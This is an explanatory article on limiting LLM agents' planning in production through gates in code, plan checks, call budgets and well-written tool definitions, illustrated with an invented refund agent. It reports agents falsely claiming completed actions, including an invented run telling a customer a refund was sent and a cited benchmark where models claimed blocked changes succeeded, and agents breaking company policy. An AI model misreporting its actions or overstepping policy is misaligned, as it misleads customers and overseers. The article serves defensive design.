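# Constraining a language model's planning in production: tool definitions, allowed actions and completion criteria

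## How a language model plans with tools, and what can be constrained

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Because it only produces text, it cannot issue a refund by itself. Developers therefore give it tools, which are functions in their own software, such as a database search or a payment, that the model can request by name. When a program runs the model in a loop, so that the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, the whole system is called an agent. The planner is the model in its role of choosing the steps and their order. The harness is the program that sends the model text, runs the tools and ends the loop.

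Agents of this kind answer customers, edit code and update business records. They are useful largely because nobody has to specify every path a case may take in advance. But with that freedom, the model may also try to call a tool that does not exist, stop halfway, or spend money on steps that achieve nothing. Engineers therefore limit the planner from outside, and how reliably a limit works depends on where in the loop they put it.

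### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online kitchenware shop lets an agent with five tools handle refund requests. (The shop, the agent and both runs below are invented.)

| Tool | What it does | Effect outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| find_order | Returns an order's items, prices and delivery date | None |
| get_refund_rules | Returns the shop's refund rules for a given reason | None |
| issue_refund | Pays an amount back to the customer's card | Moves money |
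| send_message | Sends the customer a message | The customer reads it |
| hand_to_person | Passes the case to a member of staff | Someone has work to do |

A customer writes that the teapot in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The first turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model a request. It contains the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the tool definitions. Each definition gives a tool's name, a description of its use and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and their types.
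2. The model returns a tool call: the name find_order and the order number 4417, in a fixed format that a program can read.
3. The dispatcher, the part of the harness that receives tool calls, checks the call and either runs the matching function or refuses.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model receives with its next request.
5. The harness sends the longer context back. The model answers with another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or with plain text and no call, and the loop ends.

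The large providers all describe this division of labour. In OpenAI's guide to function calling, the application runs the code and returns the output. Google's documentation for its Gemini models also assigns execution to the application, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, put the loop into symbols. At step t the planner π receives the agent's memory mₜ and the tool descriptions D, and produces an action:

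aₜ ∼ π(mₜ, D)

The action is either a reply in ordinary language or a pair (κ, i) of a tool κ and its input i. For a pair, the environment runs the tool and returns an observation, yₜ₊₁ = Exec_κ(i), which goes into the memory for the next step. The sign ∼ means that the planner's action is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions in different runs. A tool call takes effect when Exec runs, and for the shop's tools Exec is ordinary code that the shop controls.

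A sentence announcing an action therefore has no effect unless a tool call comes with it. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated customers, the harness runs a tool only when the agent writes a bracketed marker on a line of its own. When a customer wanted to return a pair of boots, the model Muse Glimmer 30B announced a look-up or a validation in seven consecutive replies without writing the marker. Of that model's 1,452 customer-service conversations, 660 contained no tool call. The model may not be at fault, since the software serving it could have discarded calls that arrived on a separate channel, but the result for the customer was the same because no request reached the code that runs tools.

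This arrangement also makes the harness the natural place to set limits, because every call to the shop's own tools must pass through the dispatcher, which can block it before it runs. But providers run some tools on their own servers. When a developer switches on Anthropic's web search or code execution, for example, the call normally runs on Anthropic's servers and the harness receives it only afterwards. Tools from outside suppliers also need care. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own guardrails. Anyone evaluating an agent should therefore check which of its calls the dispatcher can block.

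### A good run and a bad one

For the cracked teapot the right sequence is short:

1. find_order, with the number 4417. The result shows one teapot at $38, delivered three days ago.
2. get_refund_rules, with the reason "damaged". The rules give back the full price if the customer reports the damage within 30 days.
3. issue_refund, for the teapot and $38. The payment provider returns a refund number.
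4. send_message, telling the customer that $38 is on its way.

The model then returns a line of text with no tool call, and the loop ends. The whole run takes four tool calls and five requests to the model. If the rules had excluded the item, the model would have called hand_to_person instead of issuing the refund.

The tools don't enforce this order. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a similar set of tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, and only then pay the refund. The refund tool in that testbed pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, "exactly as a real payments API would", since payment systems usually don't include the shop's refund rules.

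In the bad run, the model starts from the same message, calls find_order and receives the order. It skips the refund rules and writes a short script to compute the refund, including a 15% restocking fee that appears nowhere in the shop's policy. It tries to call a tool named run_python to execute the script, but the shop has no such tool, so the dispatcher returns an error. The model then does the calculation in its own text and gets $32.30. It calls find_order three more times with the same number and gets the same teapot order each time. Finally, it calls send_message to tell the customer that $32.30 is on its way to the card, and ends with a tidy summary of the case.

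The trajectory (the full record of the run's messages, calls and results) contains no call to issue_refund, so nobody sent the refund the customer is waiting for. The customer also expects the wrong amount.

### Actions, completion and spending

The bad run went wrong in three separate respects, and a fix for one leaves the others as they were.

One constraint is on which actions the agent can take. Its allowed-action set is the tools and argument values open to it at a given point in a run. The request for run_python fell outside that set, which is easy to catch. OpenAI's sample dispatcher maps known names to their functions and raises an error for any other name. But checking names doesn't catch a valid tool called at the wrong time. If the model had called issue_refund for $500 before reading the rules, the call would have passed the name check. It would also have passed a format check,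 even under strict mode, which makes the model's arguments match the schema, because 500 is a valid number.

A developer can also constrain when the task counts as finished. By default, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the refund has been issued. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A completion criterion is a condition on the outcome that a program can test. For the teapot, it might be that the payment provider's records show a $38 refund against order 4417. By that test, the bad run was a false success, meaning that the agent reported the task complete when it wasn't.

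Blocking a model's actions does not stop it from making false claims about them. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran 19 current models on simulated business tasks, including refunds. They put a gateway between the agent and the company's systems that let the agent read data but blocked every change. In most tasks, the gateway also returned an error stating that nothing had changed. The block held in all 2,337 runs, but 290 runs contained a false claim about an action or a record, typically that a refused change had gone through. Every model made such a claim at least once.

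The remaining matter is how much a run may spend. Three of the four look-ups in the bad run were redundant calls, which the harness could have dropped without losing anything the task needed. They cost more than they seem to, because each request carries the whole context so far. If the opening request is s tokens long and each turn adds about d more, then n requests send

n·s + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The good run made five requests and sent 5s + 10d. The bad run made seven and sent 7s + 21d, so two extra requests more than doubled the accumulated part. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in Codex. Providers soften it by reusing earlier computation when the beginning of the context has not changed, and with that reuse the cost of running the model grows roughly in line with the length of the conversation.

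A call budget limits the calls, time or money that one run can use. Developers may have to set one themselves. Anthropic's kit for building agents can cap turns and dollars, but both caps default to "No limit", according to the company's *How the agent loop works*, which recommends setting a budget for agents in production.

### An instruction in the prompt and a check in code

A developer can express most of these limits in the system prompt or in code. The shop could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model never to issue a refund before reading the refund rules. Or it could program the dispatcher to record each call and refuse issue_refund until get_refund_rules has returned a result.

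The sentence becomes part of π's input and shifts the distribution from which the model draws its next action. A good instruction may make the forbidden action rare, but the model can still draw it. The check sits between the planner and Exec. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines such a check, called a gate, as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. If the gate returns reject, the tool does not run. The result does not depend on how the model words its request or on any customer claim the model has accepted.

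Vendors give the same advice about their own models. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to its programming agent, says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. According to the guide, the model will follow the instruction most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests.

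Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a fairly small open model of 26 billion parameters broke company policy in simulated customer-service tasks. With the policy in the system prompt and no other safeguard, 30.8% of the calls that changed something in the retail tasks broke the policy, as did 66.3% in the airline tasks. With a gate in code, the figures fell to 6.9% and 2.6%. The airline figure without the gate depends on how strictly one reads a clause about asking the customer for confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%. A gate stops only what its rules describe, and these rules came from an automatic translation of the policy that presumably missed some cases, so the remaining violations do not mean that the model overrode the gate's rules.

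Using a larger model does not prevent policy violations. When Yu and colleagues ran the airline tasks without a gate on Llama-3.3-70B, a model of 70 billion parameters, it broke the policy in 86.9% of the calls that changed something. More capable models attempt forbidden changes too. Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of an agent running GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, and the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 airline runs. Success on the tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They ran the experiment only once, the error margins were wide, and they did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have done as well. The case for enforcing rules in code does not depend much on the size of that gain. A shop that pays out real money wants to know that a certain payment cannot happen, and even a very high success rate does not guarantee that.

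Checks can also fail, because they enforce whatever their author wrote, including mistakes. In the raw output of their translation, Yu and colleagues found a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included the two look-up tools the agent needed to identify anyone. The shop could make the same mistake by requiring a known order before any call, including find_order. Reddy and colleagues used four gates, and the one on baggage changes was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. Even when a gate refuses an action correctly, the agent may not complete the task. In one of their tasks, the agent ran into the same gate repeatedly and never found a permitted way forward.

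Some rules cannot be written as code. A gate can compare $38 with the price on the order and count the days since delivery. But judgement is needed to tell whether the customer's photograph shows a crack in the glaze or only a shadow. For that, the shop has to rely on the model and the instructions it gives the model, or on the person reached through hand_to_person.

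## Choosing how much of the plan to leave to the model

A gate checks only one call at a time, so the developer also has to decide who chooses the sequence of calls. One option is to write the sequence in code and use the model only within individual steps. Another is to have the model write a complete plan for each case, which code checks before any tool runs. The teapot agent had more freedom than either option allows, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

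### A sequence fixed in code

In the fixed version, an ordinary program calls find_order and get_refund_rules, works out the amount, pays it and sends the reply. The model reads the complaint, extracts the order number and the reason, and later writes the reply. It cannot skip the refund rules or add a restocking fee, because the program determines the next call and the amount. The shop can test every path through the program before launch, and a refund takes two requests to the model instead of the five in the good run.

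Most teams with agents in use seem to build them this way. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and 6 in pilot use. In 16 of the 20, engineers had laid out the workflow in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. The teams deliberately limited autonomy to keep the agents controllable and let experts oversee them. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

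A fixed sequence breaks when a request doesn't fit it. The customer may want a new teapot instead of the money, or a refund to a different card because the old one has expired. The developer can add a branch for each of these, but customers will keep asking for combinations that nobody thought of. At best, the program can then call hand_to_person. If nobody wrote a check for requests that match no branch, the program issues the standard refund even when the customer asked for a replacement.

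### Choosing one step at a time

Developers often call the step-by-step design ReAct, after a 2022 method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. Its advantage is that each choice can use all the information gathered so far. If find_order shows two teapots, the next step can be to ask which one broke, even though nobody planned that question.

The drawback is that there is no plan to inspect before the first tool runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agents, found no study that could guarantee in advance that a plan built one step at a time would be sound. *Beyond ReAct* argues for planning the whole task first because a model that decides step by step may also pick actions that look good locally but don't help complete the task.

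*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 tasks, such as routing parcels or moving patients between hospital beds, both by having them write the whole plan at once and by having them act through tools, one action at a time. The models read each task in plain English. A program checked whether every action was legal and whether the plan reached the goal, using a formal description, hidden from the models, of when each action is possible and what it changes. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote the whole plan at once. The best result with tools was 40%.

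The step-by-step agents could have done as well, because they were able to fetch the task description, write a full plan and then carry it out. They could also check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. An impossible action ended the attempt immediately, and about two thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended this way. Adding a second call to the same model to review each action did not raise the success rate.

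Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models identified them as unsolvable in under 10% of attempts. A refund agent will regularly get requests that the rules forbid, so it needs an explicit alternative, such as hand_to_person, and the shop should test whether the agent uses it.

These results probably understate what current models can do. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models that had not been trained for long reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, and ran each set-up once. They found larger differences between models than between prompting methods, so a newer model might well narrow the gap.

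### Checking a whole plan before it runs

When the model writes the plan first, the harness can treat it as data. The plan is a list of steps, each with a tool name and arguments, and each argument has a type (an order number, an amount of money) and a source. A script that calls the tools is also a plan, but its loops and branches make it harder to check. For a plain list, the check is short:

1. Every step names a declared tool.
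2. Every argument comes from the customer's message, from the result of an earlier step, or from a list of permitted values in the tool's schema.
3. The ordering rules hold. At the shop, get_refund_rules must come before issue_refund, and issue_refund before any message announcing a refund.
4. The plan has no more than a set number of steps, say six.

A valid plan for the cracked teapot looks like this:

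```
1  find_order(order = customer.order_number)
2  get_refund_rules(reason = "damaged")
3  issue_refund(order = customer.order_number,
                item = step1.item, amount = step1.price)
4  send_message(notice = "refund_sent", amount = step3.amount)
```

Here customer.order_number stands for the order number in the customer's message, and step1.price for the price that find_order will return. The plan contains no dollar amounts because the model wrote it before find_order ran. The reason "damaged" and the notice "refund_sent" come from lists in the tool definitions.

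An invalid plan, with some of the mistakes of the bad run, might be:

```
1  find_order(order = customer.order_number)
2  run_python(script = "price * 0.85", price = step1.price)
3  issue_refund(order = customer.order_number,
                item = step1.item, amount = 32.30)
4  send_message(notice = "refund_sent", amount = step5.amount)
```

This plan has four errors. The shop has no tool called run_python, the amount 32.30 has no source, no step reads the refund rules before the payment, and the last line refers to a step 5 that does not exist. The harness returns all four errors to the model and asks for a new plan. The validator in *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, works similarly. It accepts only permitted names, rejects references to the same or a later step, and reports all the errors it finds.

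Rules about where a value comes from need careful wording. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, require the amount of an airline refund to depend on a look-up of the same reservation. Translated to the shop, the rule is

∀c : issue_refund, ∃c′ : find_order such that result(c′) ⇝ amount(c) and order(c′) = order(c)

where ⇝ means that the first value feeds into the second. That blocks an invented number. But a price less 15% also depends on the look-up, so the restocking fee would pass. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) has a stricter rule that would stop it: any calculation must use a function that the developers have supplied, and the model cannot add functions of its own.

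The check also does not catch errors of judgement. If the customer had changed their mind, a plan that gave "damaged" as the reason would still pass, because "damaged" is a permitted reason.

He and colleagues let plans branch, and use a program verifier to check every path through them. In one example, the plan looked up a flight reservation, checked that the customer had booked within the last 24 hours, and cancelled it. The verifier rejected the plan before any tool ran because it never checked whether the customer had already flown. On 114 retail tasks with simulated customers, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 46.5% without breaking a rule when the policy was only in the prompt, and 90.4% with the full system.

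Little of that gain seems to come from checking the plan in advance. When He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on airline tasks, the check raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 44% to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. Adding a library of verified sub-plans raised the scores to 50% and 38%. Enforcing the rules on each call during the run then raised both to about 60%. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, which may have favoured their system.

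With the sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans were valid within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The shop could prepare a sub-plan for "refund a single damaged item" and let the model combine it with others.

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model check each plan in advance for undeclared tools, bad arguments and unmet conditions. On a benchmark of multi-step function calls, the share of GPT-5.4's runs without an invalid call rose from 47% to 94%, but the agent finished the same number of tasks with or without the check. On 164 airline and retail tasks, the check brought no reliable improvement. They suggest, but did not test, that a customer's replies make advance plans out of date.

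### When to replan

A plan that passed every check can still meet a result that it does not fit. The developer should define in advance which events call for a new plan:

- **A tool keeps failing.** One retry is enough for a dropped connection. If issue_refund times out, though, the harness must first find out whether the payment went through.
- **A result contradicts the plan.** The valid plan above pays the full price, so it no longer applies if the refund rules exclude the item or allow only half.
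- **The customer adds something.** A request for a replacement teapot changes the goal.

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, make a similar distinction in a travel-booking system, where a conventional planning program orders the steps and model-based agents carry them out. The system retries a step when its execution fails, and replans when a booking succeeds but conflicts with the rest of the plan, for instance because the times no longer fit.

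The new plan has to pass the same checks and account for what has already happened, so that it does not repeat a payment. The number of new plans also needs a limit. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) allows at most three requests to the model per task: one to write the plan, an optional one to repair it, and one to interpret the results. *SPA* (2026), a system built for security, allows no repair and ends the run at the first tool failure. A reasonable rule for the shop would be to allow one or two new plans and then use hand_to_person.

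Replanning during a conversation is expensive. He and colleagues made a new plan every time the customer wrote, which was the main reason the average retail task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.64 instead of $0.37. An agent that often has to ask questions might do better to plan only as far as the next reply.

### Why short plans are favoured

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, the refund agent's four-step plan succeeds 92% of the time, a ten-step plan 82%, and a fifty-step plan 36%.

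Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, derive a more detailed version for tasks in which a single mistake can make the goal unreachable. They separate planning errors, where the model decides on a bad action, from sampling errors, where it decides on a good one and then outputs something else. For a task of at least T steps, the chance of success when acting step by step is at most

((1 − εₚ)(1 − εₛδ_b) + εₚεₛδᵣ)ᵀ

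εₚ and εₛ are the rates of the two errors, δ_b is the chance that a slip ruins a good decision, and δᵣ is the chance that a slip corrects a bad one. With no slips and εₚ = 0.02, the expression reduces to 0.98ⁿ, as in the simple calculation.

TAPE tested the idea on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull a box back from a wall. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, solved 5% of the puzzles step by step, 17% when it first wrote a plan and kept it in its context, and 46% with TAPE's method. In that method, the model writes several plans, and software merges them into one graph and uses a conventional solver to choose a path within the budget. The software then lets the model output only the next planned action, and builds a new graph if the result differs from the prediction. Success fell to 38% without replanning and to 36% when the model was free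 to depart from the plan. Each figure has a margin of about five points, so the contribution of any one part is uncertain, but the overall gain is large. GPT-5 nano, a stronger model, also improved, from about 66% to 98%.

The independence assumption fails in most business software, where mistakes are easier to recover from than in Sokoban. An agent that calls find_order with a mistyped number gets an error and can try again. If it repairs half of its failed steps, the effective reliability per step rises from 0.98 to 0.99, and ten steps succeed 90% of the time.

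Rezaeian and colleagues measured such repairs. They write the overall success rate as

P(success) = q·s + (1 − q)·r

where q is the share of runs without an invalid call, s is the success rate of those runs, and r is the success rate of the rest. In their most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick worked from unchecked plans and got through only 10 of 200 runs without an invalid call. All 10 succeeded, but so did 138 of the other 190, for an overall rate of 74%. Recovery is far from certain, however. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 made an invalid call in 61 of its step-by-step runs and completed none of those tasks.

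The software could not carry out these calls, which makes them the easiest mistakes to notice. But it will carry out a refund of $380 instead of $38, and the agent may have no tool to get the money back. Failures can also share a cause. If the model misreads the order number and the wrong number happens to exist, every later step goes wrong. A short plan is therefore most valuable where steps have lasting effects, while an extra look-up adds little risk.

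### How long agents run in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* combined interviews with an online survey. Pan and colleagues received 306 valid survey responses and narrowed them to the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The interviewed teams attributed their limits to the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning and response time.

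These answers describe common practice among people who had put an agent into use. They do not prove that short runs made those agents succeed, and the researchers found many respondents through their own professional networks. The answers also date from July to October 2025.

Later studies measure autonomy in other ways, and most still find people closely involved. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) asked 12 companies for the highest level, on a scale from 0 to 5, at which they use agents in production for software development. Seven were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agent products, lists six whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database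 changes and run without human involvement.

### The case for longer plans

Limits that made sense in 2025 may now be too tight. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, was about 50 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, is about 12 hours, and the strongest models METR had measured by October 2026 were probably at 16 hours or more.

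A shop would want a success rate much higher than 50%. At 80%, the corresponding task length was only 3 to 4 hours. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Even so, four steps are very few for a model that can do hours of work.

Models have also become much better at writing long plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best specialised planning program solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had over 200 steps. GPT-3.5 had solved none. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 still planned much better with a conventional planner attached, but Gemini 3 Flash reached about 97% with or without one.

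These results are a strong argument against assuming that a model cannot plan. They give less support for letting it act unchecked, because Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator and discarded those that failed. The models also received a complete formal description of each problem, which customers will not provide.

The kitchenware shop's ordinary refund has four steps in a known order, so a fixed sequence suits it. Unusual requests could go to an agent. The agent could choose its look-ups freely, because look-ups change nothing, but it would have to submit a plan for checking before paying anyone or sending a message. If a new model handles unusual requests well in tests, the shop can raise the step limit and send fewer of those requests to its staff.

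## Writing the tool definitions

Whether the model plans one step at a time or all at once, it can plan only with the tools that the developer has declared. It never receives the code behind a tool, so it has to work out what the tool does from the definition, which has four parts:

| Part | What it contains | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A short identifier, such as issue_refund | The model, to request the tool; the dispatcher, to find the function |
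| Description | An account in ordinary language of what the tool does and when to call it | The model |
| Argument schema | The arguments, their types, their permitted values and which of them are required | The model; the dispatcher, to check the call |
| Strict setting | Whether the arguments must fit the schema | The software that runs the model |

Developers usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard notation for structured data. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, in a syntax it trained its models on, and bills them as input tokens. A 300-token definition adds 1,500 tokens across the five requests of the good run, although caching lowers the price.

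### From a poor definition to a good one

Poor definitions are common. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools that use MCP, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Language models scored each description against a rubric, and 97.1% had at least one defect. The rubric was demanding because it also required limitations and examples, but 56% of the descriptions did not clearly state the tool's purpose.

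The shop's first attempt at issue_refund might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Processes a refund.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "id":       {"type": "string"},
      "amount":   {"type": "number"},
      "currency": {"type": "string"},
      "full":     {"type": "boolean"},
      "partial":  {"type": "boolean"},
      "reason":   {"type": "string"}
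    }
  }
}
```

OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. Here the intern would have to ask whether `id` means the order, the item or the customer. The schema also accepts contradictory calls, such as one that sets both `full` and `partial` to true. Because `reason` can be any text, "cracked" and "arrived broken" would reach the shop's code as two different reasons.

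A better version:

```
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays the customer back for one item, to the card
    used for the order. The shop's software works out the amount.
    Call this only after get_refund_rules has shown that the item
    qualifies. Do not use it for replacements or store credit, or
    to find out whether a refund is possible.
    Returns refund_id and the amount paid.
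    Errors: not_allowed and already_refunded mean that this call
    paid nothing; do not repeat it. status_unknown means that the
    payment may have gone through; call hand_to_person.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item_id": {"type": "string",
        "description": "The item_id returned by find_order,
          for example 4417-1"},
      "reason": {"type": "string",
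        "enum": ["damaged", "wrong_item", "never_arrived",
                 "changed_mind", "other"]}
    },
    "required": ["item_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

(The description runs over several lines here only for legibility.)

The tool no longer takes the amount and the currency as arguments because the program already has them. It gets the price from the order and the refundable share from the rules, so the model can no longer deduct a 15% restocking fee. If the shop wanted its agent to negotiate partial refunds, the amount would have to stay, and the dispatcher would have to check it. OpenAI's guide goes further in a similar example, where submit_refund() needs no arguments if the customer has already picked an order from a menu, because code supplies the order number. The kitchenware shop's customers type the number into a message, so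 the model has to pass it on at least once, to find_order.

The definition no longer includes full and partial, so no call can set both. The single item_id also stops the model from combining order 4417 with an item from another order, which separate order and item arguments would allow.

The enum lists the permitted values. Each value corresponds to one of the shop's refund rules except "other", for which the code always returns not_allowed so that the case goes to a person. The program could copy the reason from the call to get_refund_rules, but the agent may look up the rules for two reasons before deciding which one applies.

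The description now says when not to call the tool. Without that sentence, a customer who asked for a new teapot might get money instead. The description also explains what the tool returns, which matters even more if the model writes code to process the result. It covers the errors too, because different errors call for different reactions.

Limits should go into the schema wherever it can express them. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives an example from Google Calendar, whose documentation limits a page of results to 250 entries. The schema omits this limit, so software that enforces only the schema would accept a request for 1,000 entries.

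Developers can also add example calls. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests. They help most with nested or optional arguments and with formats that the schema leaves open, such as how to write a date. OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse. issue_refund has only two arguments, so it probably doesn't need examples.

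### Which parts change what the model does

Much of this advice comes from vendors. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, ran a controlled test of one part of it: what makes a model choose one tool over another that does the same job. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, requests such as sending an email or placing an order. The tools on offer in each main comparison differed in only one part of the definition, and the researchers rotated their order. They then fitted the model

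Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

where Y is the position of the chosen tool. For names and schemas, xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common version and 0 if it has a rarer one. For descriptions, 1 stands for the fuller version. γᵢ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. Other things being equal, the version coded 1 has its odds of selection multiplied by e^β.

The argument schema had the largest effect on which tool the models chose. Among the estimates clearly different from zero, the median size was 3.82 for the schema and 1.48 for the name of the supplier's server, or factors of about 46 and 4. Models usually preferred separate arguments to a single bundled one. Descriptions that also explained the arguments or results helped, with 21 of 30 estimates clearly positive and none clearly negative. The tool's own name made a clear difference in only 6 of 29 estimates. When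 only the names differed, the models often chose whichever tool came first.

In one experiment, the models chose an email tool in only 1% to 10% of trials when its recipient argument was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, and in 35% to 51% when it was named `receiver`. The likely reason is that `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the request contained an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field. The shop's `item_id` carries a similar risk, so its description explains where the value comes from.

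Every tool in the main comparisons could do the job, so these figures measure preferences, not mistakes. Li and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or set it to its minimum, and they never ran the tools. The shop's five tools do different things, so effects this large are unlikely among them. Such effects would matter if the shop added its payment provider's own refund tool alongside issue_refund.

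Tool names may matter more for small models. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that renaming tools to suit Llama 3.1 8B raised how often it chose the right tool from 58.1% to 62.9%.

Hasan and colleagues tested whether better tool descriptions help agents complete tasks. They had a language model rewrite the descriptions in a benchmark of 231 tasks, then ran four models from 2025. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points. Of 24 combinations of model and subject area, 13 improved and 4 got worse. The median number of steps rose by 67%, but part of that increase may come from differences between studies, because the researchers took the baseline for three of the models from an earlier study. They ran the fourth model with both sets of descriptions. It averaged fewer steps with the new ones (7.0 instead of 9.5), and its success rate rose from 15.6% to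 21.2%.

Shorter descriptions sometimes worked better than longer ones. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrites, and 67.5% with shorter rewrites that contained only the tool's purpose and guidelines for its use. On location tasks, it succeeded 31% of the time with the full rewrites and 20% with the shorter ones. Each area had only a few dozen tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

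The shop will have to test its own wording. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* recommends collecting requests that name the product, requests that only describe the desired outcome, and requests that should not trigger the tool. For issue_refund, the collection should include "my teapot came in pieces and I want my money back" as a request that describes the outcome, and "how long do refunds take?" as one that should not trigger the tool.

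### How strict mode works

A model can have a good schema in its context and still write "cracked" as the reason. Strict mode prevents this during generation, by a technique that Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls grammar-constrained sampling:

1. Before the model generates anything, software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid.
2. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, as it always does.
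3. A parser keeps track of the arguments written so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result.
4. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. The software draws a token from what is left, the parser moves forward, and the process repeats from step 2 until the arguments are complete.

Step 3 is harder than it sounds because tokens don't match the grammar's symbols one to one. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that one token may cover several symbols or only part of one.

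Let p(v | y) be the model's probability for token v after the text y, and let A be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point. The software then draws from

q(v | y) = p(v | y) / Σ_{w∈A} p(w | y) if v is in A, and q(v | y) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has reached the reason for the cracked teapot, and its next token is one of these four:

| Next token | p | Allowed | q |
|---|---|---|---|
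| cracked | 0.55 | No | 0 |
| damaged | 0.36 | Yes | 0.90 |
| broken | 0.05 | No | 0 |
| wrong | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |

The allowed tokens' probabilities add up to 0.40, so "damaged" gets 0.36/0.40 = 0.90. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this sum the feasible mass. When it is very low, the restriction greatly changes the outcome. If a customer complained that the teapot smelled of paint and the list had no "other", the model might put 98% of its probability on words outside the list. Strict mode would scale the remaining 2% up to 100% and return a valid reason to which the model had given a very low probability.

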